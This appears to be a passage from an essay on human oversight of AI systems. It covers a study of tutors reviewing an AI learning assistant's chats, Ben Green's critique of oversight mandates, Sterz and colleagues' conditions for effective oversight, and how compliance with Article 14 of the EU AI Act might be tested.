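Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. They read the conversations afterwards, so their role was asynchronous correction.

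The tutors managed the workload but found the work repetitive, calling it "boring" and "like a chore". They also didn't know whether their comments had any effect. For most of the term the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them change the assistant. The researchers used the comments once, in week 9, to revise the assistant's instructions.

That week they also gave the tutors a new interface. The tutors liked choosing which conversations to review and sharing interesting ones with colleagues. All but one rated themselves more competent at the task than before, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for a missing link between a person's corrections and the system's behaviour.

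The fifth of the six questions therefore matters for attention as well as for classification. People who never learn what happened to their corrections have less reason to make careful ones. The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one tutor objected to a behaviour in one chat and to its opposite in another. Nobody can count the errors a reviewer missed until there is an agreed standard.

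The study had only eight participants on one course, and the new interface arrived in the same week as the revised instructions. The researchers studied the tutors' experience but did not measure the share of faults they caught, so the results cannot show that bored tutors caught fewer. The researchers could have tested this by planting a few faulty conversations each week.

### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

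Ben Green raises a more basic objection, that rules requiring human oversight may legitimise flawed systems (summarised in Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, 2024). Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that many restrict fully automated decisions or call for human discretion. But there is little evidence that people can reliably correct these systems. Reviewers accept wrong outputs and sometimes override right ones. If a government assumes that a reviewer will catch the errors, it may approve a system that it would otherwise have rejected. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do so.

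It is also ironic to ask people to supervise software that is supposed to outperform them. For example, an agency may buy an AI because its staff make too many mistakes, then name the same staff as the safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, operators did find automated systems' errors, and better design can help them do so. In one approach, the software offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. The software proceeds alone if the list has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer.

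They also set out four conditions that a person must meet to be effective: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A person can fail the third condition if the job is so dull that an ordinary person could not help losing concentration. With these conditions, regulators can require something more specific than a person's presence. The conditions describe what oversight needs, but do not show that many workplaces can provide it. Baum co-wrote this paper, the 2026 framework and the tutor study, so the three do not independently support one another.

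Another reply is that Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is meant to add to accuracy and testing rather than replace them. But in practice authorities sometimes accept a person as a substitute, as Arizona did with Uber's operators and Utah's officials partly did when they defended the renewals pilot.

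Green's objection is therefore strong against any rule that a company can satisfy by naming a person. Whether it applies to Article 14 depends on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to expensive studies of how well oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that somebody has completed a training course. Uber's test car might have passed such a check. A company whose reviewer only clicks "approve" would find it much harder to satisfy an inspector who asks for the catch rate on planted errors, the longest response time at peak load and the system's error rate without the reviewer.
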